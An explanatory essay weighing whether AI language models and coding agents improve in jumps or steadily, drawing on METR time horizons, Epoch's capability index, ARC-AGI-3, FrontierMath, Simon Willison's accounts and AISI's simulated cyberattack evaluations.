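# Are AI coding agents and language models improving in jumps? The evidence, and how to read each new result

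## What "improvement" means and how it is measured

In November 2026 three large US laboratories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each put a new flagship language model on general release. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write prose and computer code. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted twelve models from these three companies and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year.

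Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each cite a test on which their model led. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the new model at 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 42.8% for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reported that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to a limited group of users. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that the model then led the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, by one point. By 18 November, the index stood at 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Carbon. A week later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked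 Astra first on its own set of 206 tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

Many records track how much AI systems improved in November, but they differ on which system is ahead and by how much.

A list of record scores leaves out some improvements, such as lower costs. OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the same day as Astra. Mynavi News reports that Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, the same as September's GPT-6 Astra, at about a sixth of the cost per task ($1.01 compared with $6.24).

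### What the tests are testing

A language model by itself turns text into more text. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it signals that the task is finished. The loop needs software around the model, called the *harness* (some researchers call it a scaffold), which gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops.

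Harnesses affect scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and reran five models on the same tasks. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old software. METR took this as reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when a headline names only the model.

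A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, that models usually do very badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until the best models reach 100%, or whatever lower ceiling the errors in the benchmark allow. The benchmark is then *saturated*, meaning that it no longer separates the best models from one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. This makes it hard to compare models over longer periods, because no ordinary test is both hard enough for the *frontier models* of 2026 (those at or near the best measured capability at a given date) and easy enough for those of 2020. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, both explained below, are attempts to solve this problem.

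### Three senses of "jump"

Much of the argument about whether AI improves in jumps comes from people using "jump" to mean different things. Some mean a large rise in a score. Others mean a rise above the trend of earlier progress. Still others, usually people who use the tools for work, mean that a tool has become good enough to be useful.

Claude Fable 5.2 was a jump in the sense of a large rise. Anthropic reports that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which the company lists under knowledge work, against 17.9% for Fable 5.1. It was not a jump in the sense of usefulness, at least for one employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

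The Remote Labor Index figures cannot show whether Fable 5.2 departed from a trend, because two scores are too few to establish one. September's GPT-6 Astra is easier to check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record of 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score on that index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and a little over twenty months of growth at that rate gives a prediction of about 167 for September 2026. Astra's record therefore matches the existing trend almost exactly.

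How useful a model is also depends on who is using it and for what. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but that it was the model to use for a difficult, complex or long task. A small rise in success rate can also matter more than a large one. If a firm will give a job to an agent only if the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time, a rise from 79% to 81% would change a good deal in how the firm works, while a rise from 40% to 70% would change nothing because the agent would still fall short of the threshold.

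### The time horizon, step by step

In response to saturation, METR began measuring tasks by how long they take people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025.

METR times people with suitable expertise as they attempt each task, or estimates the time where it has no such attempts. Rein gives examples of tasks of different lengths. Picking the file most likely to hold a password from a handful of file names takes a few seconds. Writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes a machine-learning engineer roughly eight hours, near the top of the original range.

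METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If three people need 30, 60 and 480 minutes, the ordinary average is 190 minutes and the geometric mean is about 95.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that the time a task takes people doesn't fully capture its difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, yet in some sense it is harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out this kind of difficulty. Plenty of tests already have questions that few people can answer, and models that do very well on them have still failed at fairly mundane tasks. The time a task takes people with the relevant background is meant to capture something closer to the number of actions it needs, an intuition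 Rein called "mushy". A long time horizon therefore indicates that a model can do long tasks, and only loosely that it can do intellectually hard ones.

Next, models attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often each one succeeds. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. In the March 2025 results, they succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

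The last step is to draw a smooth curve through each model's successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the chance that the model completes it, and h and b are estimated for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithms are base 2, b measures the effect of one doubling of task length.

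For example, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of 170 tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, was 27 minutes. We can calculate b from these two figures. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives b ≈ 0.41.

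A value of 0.41 means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 24-hour task is 2.32 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the formula gives a 28% chance of success. The table applies the same curve to other lengths, and its last column shows what would happen if the horizon doubled while b stayed the same.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success, h = 289 minutes | Predicted success if h doubles to 578 minutes |
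|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 79% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 53% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 37% |

Because the slope is gentle, doubling the horizon raises the chance of success on any single task by at most ten percentage points, even though the doubling looks dramatic on a chart. Someone with one five-hour job to hand over would see its chance of success rise from 50% to 60%, and might reasonably not notice.

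The figures are also less exact than they look. METR's confidence interval for the 289 minutes ran from 110 to 1,268, and only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, so the 24-hour estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR has since enlarged the set. In January 2026 it expanded the set to 228 tasks and revised its estimate for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes. On 20 November it published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, described the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

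The same article noted that people often misinterpret METR's chart. The horizon measures how long tasks take human experts, and the most common mistake is to think that a model with a five-hour horizon works for five hours. The AI will usually finish much faster than the experts, as Fox points out in a footnote to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Models also fail some tasks shorter than their horizon, and assuming they don't is the other mistake. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, but the curve above shows it failing more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. METR made this clear from the start, writing in March 2025 that the best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes.

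### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a time horizon requires timing people as they do the tasks, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI instead calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from existing benchmark scores.

Epoch assumes that each model has a single number for its ability. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty, and a slope that governs how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. The expected score is again a logistic curve:

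expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch's formula is almost the same as METR's. METR finds a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. Epoch can do this because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard one. A and C have no benchmark in common, but each can be compared with B. If both slopes are 1, the curve puts A level with the easy benchmark's difficulty and B about 2.2 units above it. B is also about 2.2 units below the hard benchmark's difficulty, where C sits, so C is about 4.4 units above A. Epoch does this for all its models and benchmarks at once and estimates the slopes too. It scores a model only if it has at least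 four benchmark results for it.

This procedure does not fix the units. The predicted scores stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by 100, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Epoch therefore sets the scale by choosing two reference points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 166 means nothing on its own, and it does not mean a model is 11% more capable than one at 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. Epoch noted that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model's score can also drift slightly when Epoch adds new results and refits everything, even if the model's own results have not changed.

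A single score per model hides differences between fields, and Epoch publishes separate indices for some of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and 170 in mathematics, which was a record. In software engineering it scored 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's older Fable 5.1. Anyone who cares mainly about coding agents would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from the overall index.

### Four views of the record

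Observers draw four different conclusions from these measurements. Some hold that progress comes in repeated jumps, when a particular release lets agents do work they could not do before, and that averages over many tests hide these jumps. Others think capability has grown steadily and only appears to jump, because companies release models at intervals and users notice when one crosses the level they need. A third group believes that growth is speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. They can cite METR's recent assessment of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Finally, the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks badly overstate what the models can do in real work,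 and by a growing margin.

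## The case that progress comes in repeated jumps

People who believe that AI improves in jumps often start from their own work. They had tried a tool and put it aside, then began using it every day after a particular release. Simon Willison (2026) gives a detailed account of this kind in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. He develops Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing data, and reviews new language models on his blog. On 24 November 2026 he set out the argument of a recent keynote, that language models and coding agents had passed three "inflection points" in a year.

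### Three turning points in a year of use

Willison's first turning point came in November 2025, when coding agents became more reliable. Anthropic had introduced its agent, Claude Code, that February, but Willison didn't use it daily because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly save him time. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the agent solved most of his everyday coding problems correctly, and faster than he could have. He found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, did much the same for its rival agent, Codex. He and many other developers experimented with the agents over the December holidays, and by January they were ready to use them for real work.

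The second jump was in persistence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security holes in software and work out how to exploit them, and said it was too dangerous to release. Claude Fable 5, a restricted version that refuses security work, followed in June. The US government put it under export controls three days later, and Willison did not regain access until 1 July. He now uses "Fable class" to describe models that can solve a problem by brute force once someone defines the goal and supplies the right tools.

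Willison's examples show what he means by brute force. He asked Fable 5 to help with a display glitch in the Safari browser, and it built its own way of taking screenshots and set up a small local server to collect logs. In November he gave two later Anthropic models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. In this part of his account, he doesn't name a task that a model before Fable 5 had tried and failed, so the reader has to take his word that Fable 5 was different.

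For the third turning point, in September and October 2026, there is much better evidence of what models could do beforehand. In August, Willison asked Fable 5 to build a game about a raccoon heist. The result had 3D graphics and looked like a game, but played very badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did better, though its game was dull after about 90 seconds. In a September talk, Willison reassured his audience that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human. He then told Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September, to make a strategy game of his "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours testing new features and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

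Willison had publicly taken the opposite view, which makes him more credible here than if he had been waiting for a breakthrough. But his comparison wasn't controlled. The strategy game and the raccoon heist were different games, and he doesn't report giving the earlier models the same instruction and 12 hours to carry it out. His account also makes the other half of this turning point, 3D modelling, sound more gradual. He first noticed the ability with Fable 5, and it then improved over about four months through models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

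Willison has not decided whether November's Claude Fable 5.2 is a fourth turning point or an incremental improvement. In favour of a turning point, he lists three releases of Datasette and five of his command-line tool LLM, all within three weeks, and says the model's taste almost exactly matches his own. On 15 November he described building most of a new mapping plugin from a single prompt that pointed the model to two older plugins and a demo page. If this is a turning point, he thinks it is because Fable can build any software he can imagine and clearly describe. His uncertainty is itself useful evidence, because he was using the model heavily and was very impressed by it, yet two weeks after its release he still could not tell which it was.

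### Steps in the benchmark record

Some test scores have risen as abruptly as anything Willison describes. One of the steepest rises of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to succeed two earlier benchmarks. The model gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal from what happens, and then plan a way to win. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the games, and that the foundation tested them on about 500 members of the public without selecting for experience or ability with puzzles.

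The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reported a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release. By about the start of June, the record had risen only to 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It then rose very quickly. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for that model on 24 July, and at the start of September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness with features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

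ARC Prize also offers a reason why scores on this test might move in steps. It found that once a frontier model works out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in the games they solved. A model that has only half worked out a game may get nowhere, so a modest gain in understanding could produce a big gain in score.

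Readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the September jump, because Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. Fable 5 also still had no published score in September, as Willison pointed out. That model came out between the 1.5% and 30.16% results, and its score might have split one large jump into two smaller ones.

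FrontierMath is a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, tests research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code, but it must submit a definite answer that a program can check. It gets one point for a correct answer and no partial credit.

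On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, so the scores come from two versions of the test. The scores cover only the problems that Epoch keeps private, 48 in the original version and 41 in the corrected one.

| Period | Model or system | Original set | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.25% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 19.5% |
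| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | | 100% |

The launch-day score comes from the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5 Pro's 13% comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The result for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the 31%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the 38%. The 48% comes from AgentWiki's *Frontier Math*, which describes the co-mathematician as a system that coordinates AI agents. The same page lists 19% for Gemini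 3.1 Pro without that system. The result for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The remaining figures come from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies Epoch's published data for the corrected set.

The record score rose from 48% in May to 97.6% in September, but much of that increase probably came from correcting the faulty problems. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, noted that all models scored higher on the corrected set while their ranking stayed much the same, which suggests that right answers to the faulty problems had been marked wrong.

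Epoch's changes to the problem set could by themselves have nearly doubled GPT-5.5 Pro's score. In April it scored 39.6%, or 19 of 48 problems. If it had failed all seven problems that Epoch removed and all twelve that Epoch corrected, and would solve those twelve in their corrected form, its score would rise to 31 of 41, or 76%, without any improvement at mathematics. This is the most favourable case, but the real figure may be close. The Decoder reports about 75% on the corrected set for GPT-5.5, the ordinary version of the same model.

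Scores on the corrected set still show a large rise, but it comes earlier than the headline scores suggest. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, gets 19.5%, and GPT-5.5, from about six months later, gets about 75%, a difference of more than 20 of the 41 problems. Over the same months, the record on the original set climbed fairly evenly, by 2 to 12 points at a time. LLM Reference lists no corrected scores for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro, so the rise could have been one leap or several smaller steps. The gain from Fable 5 to Astra on the corrected set was four problems.

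Access to the questions doesn't seem to explain the gains. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 original private problems, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on those, solving 18% of them compared with 50% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

A near-perfect score on Tier 4 also doesn't carry over to harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Answers must be written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Solving two open problems is remarkable for a machine working alone, but the benchmark score is back near zero. Models usually start near the bottom of a new benchmark, so a steep climb later is normal.

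### A simulated attack and a broken trend

Computer security offers better evidence for the jump view, because the testers had estimated a trend before the new models arrived. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

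Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 looks quite different depending on whether we count steps or completed attacks. It completed a little over a third more steps, but it also completed three attacks when Opus 4.6 had completed none. Someone deciding how much to worry about autonomous attacks would reasonably care more about completed attacks, since an attack that is only mostly finished may be of little use to the attacker.

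AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always need a new model release. The second simulation supports this conclusion better than the first, which the earlier version had finished in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance more than a third of the time.

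AISI also measures time horizons on a separate set of shorter security tasks, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. This is a jump in the sense that the results exceeded what was predicted from earlier progress, and it is the only case in this section where someone had written down the prediction first.

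GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two companies produced models that could do this within weeks of each other, which makes a fluke less likely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in areas such as programming and autonomy.

It is much harder to say how far above the trend the two models are. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results give almost no information about where its limit is. Both of AISI's trend lines also rest on a small number of models, although dropping any one of them still gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI wrote that the break could be isolated or part of a new, faster trend. Steadily accelerating growth would also exceed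 each earlier estimate, without any jump.

The simulated networks are also easier targets than real ones. AISI notes that they have no active defenders and that models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The results support the claim that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once inside them, but they don't show whether it could attack a well-defended one.

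### Jumps in scores and jumps in usefulness

The models that felt like turning points mostly did not make the biggest leaps on tests, which is evidence against jumps that affect everything at once. Fable 5, Willison's second turning point, made fairly ordinary gains on coding tests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that it scored 72.9% on the coding test Cursor Bench, against 64.3% for the previous best. He told readers they could mostly skip the section on benchmarks, which had improved as usual.

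By contrast, GPT-6 Astra jumped on one benchmark but not on two others. It doubled the best published score on ARC-AGI-3 in about six weeks. But on an index of coding agents it scored 67.0, about level with Fable 5, a model from June that scored 68.1. Those figures are OpenAI's, as cited by Vellum, a company that sells tools for building with AI. Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index matched the existing trend.

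Astra also made large gains outside ARC-AGI-3. Willison reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of database migration tasks, Vellum reports 63.9% for Astra and 42.7% for Sol. But the gains were uneven, so a user's impression of the model would depend on the kind of work they gave it. ARC Prize cautions that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks, and says it doesn't regard Astra as having reached human-level general intelligence.

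Willison's turning points are jumps in the sense that a tool became good enough to be useful, and he has never claimed much more than that. On 4 January 2026, in the note that first called November 2025 an inflection point, Willison (2026) described models getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". On that description, the models improved gradually, but the amount of work he could hand over to them grew suddenly. Someone who believes in a steady trend could accept all of this. The disagreement is about which of the two changes to call progress, and a person planning next month's work understandably cares more about how much they can hand over.

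### One user's memory

The position of the "invisible line" also depends on the user. Willison is a very experienced programmer, and much of the work he describes is on his own projects. He knows what a correct result looks like and can define a goal clearly, which, by his description, a Fable class model requires. An employee working on somebody else's poorly documented system may reach the line much later, or not notice it.

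Other developers also describe a change around November 2025. *November Inflection*, by the software writer Martin Fowler (2026), dates the end of almost four decades of writing code by hand to late 2025. Willison's *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* gathers similar accounts, including one by Max Woolf, a sceptic who tried coding agents on increasingly hard projects and came away impressed. These accounts make it unlikely that Willison imagined the change. But they are not independent measurements, because *November Inflection* quotes Willison's sentence about the invisible line, and a collection of posts tagged as being about an inflection point will mostly include people who agree that there was one.

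The bigger problem is that Willison did not see the first turning point when it happened. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reviewed the model on its release day, after using a preview version for a weekend. He had used it to make 20 commits (saved sets of changes) across 39 files. When his preview access ran out on Sunday evening with work still left to do, he switched back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace. He thought Opus 4.5 was clearly excellent, but he could not say with confidence that his tasks had shown a meaningful difference between the two models.

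A year later, Willison quoted Anthropic's launch announcement, in which early testers said that tasks near-impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach. He added that this had held up. Both judgments could be right. Two days may be too short to find out what a model can do, and the December holidays gave him and many others time to try harder projects. If so, some of the change over those weeks was in the users, who learned to ask for more, and a test of the model alone would have missed that.

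Willison's list of the models responsible has also changed. In January he credited GPT-5.2 alongside Opus 4.5, but by November he credited the GPT-5.1 family instead. The periods he looks back over also fit his account of a November turning point. In a May 2026 talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) called six months a "pretty convenient" length of time because it included that turning point. His twelve-month version appeared on the anniversary of Opus 4.5's release.

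He is open about this. But companies released dozens of models over the year, and even if their quality had risen at random, a few would have stood out afterwards as the ones that mattered. A list of three turning points written at the end of the year can't show whether there were three real jumps or uneven progress in which three releases happened to suit the work of the person who wrote the list.

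This objection applies less to the other two turning points, because Willison described them nearly as they happened. He published his impression of Fable 5 after two days of use, in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), and wrote up the improved game within a month of Opus 5.5's release.

In his release-day review of Opus 4.5, Willison said he wanted each company to publish prompts that had failed on its last model and succeeded on the new one. He had also long advised people to write down the tasks that models fail at and retry them on later models. Such records would let people compare a claimed turning point with documented earlier failures instead of relying on memory. But he admitted that he had fallen behind on his own collection. Models had solved his old tasks one by one, and he had almost none left to try on Opus 4.5.

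## The case that steady growth only looks like jumps

METR's results come close to the kind of record Willison wanted. METR runs the same tasks on one model after another, so nobody has to remember what an older model failed at. The results show no sudden change in November 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, had a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 to 131 days, as METR estimates it has in recent years, it would have reached 380 to 500 minutes by late November, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Opus 4.5, the model behind Willison's first turning point, scored 320 minutes, which is, if anything, slightly behind that trend.

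On the steady view, most reported jumps are like this one. Capability improves smoothly, and the apparent jumps come from how people sample it and what they use it for.

"Steady" means that the horizon multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. Such growth still looks explosive when measured in minutes. One doubling raised the horizon from 3.5 minutes to 7, and a later one raised it from 160 to 320. METR therefore draws its chart on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance and a constant doubling time gives a straight line.

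### The trend in time horizons

The table gives some of the horizons that METR published in January 2026, with their confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
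| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR fitted trend lines with three different starting dates. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019. It doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

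Growth that keeps speeding up would produce these figures, but so would a single change of pace. Suppose the horizon doubled slowly until early 2024 and quickly after that. A line fitted from 2019 would include many slow years and a few fast ones, a line fitted from 2023 would include only one slow year, and a line fitted from 2024 would include almost none. Each later starting date would therefore give a shorter doubling time.

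Continuous acceleration would produce the same pattern, so the doubling times alone can't show whether progress comes in jumps. That depends on whether growth since 2024 has followed a straight line. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found some capabilities still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at work that needs judgment.

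The growth rate is also more certain than the individual horizons. METR treats the time each task takes people as exact, although some of these times are based on only a few attempts or on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if all of METR's times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change.

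The choice of tasks affects the rate more. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, largely because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

A single new result can therefore look like a break in the trend when it is only noise. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) thought this score had done a lot to create an impression of acceleration. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 may not have improved on GPT-5.2 at all. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to find its upper limit.

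### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a check that doesn't depend on timing people. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 143 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

The best score has risen 14 to 15 points a year since early 2024, about twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored about two points below a line that starts at o1's score and rises 14 points a year, and Astra scored about one point below it. Any jump between those releases was therefore small, at least in the average.

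The usual explanation for the bend is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best for tasks with answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. The timing doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI didn't release its reasoning model o1 until the end of 2024. But the estimated date of the bend could easily be off by some months, because there are so few frontier models to fit.

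OpenAI recently published figures on its base models that support this explanation. A *base model* has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason. The figures give each model's *perplexity*, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports little difference between the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Base models began improving again with GPT-5.3, and he describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it had little text to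 test on.

If the graph is right, base models, one of the main sources of progress, barely improved for almost three years and then improved a lot, while the overall index kept rising at about the same rate. This supports the steady view by showing that large changes in how companies build models need not cause jumps in what the models can do. It also makes the trend harder to trust as a forecast. The line stayed straight because reinforcement learning arrived while base models were stalled, and nothing guarantees that another source of progress will arrive the next time one stalls.

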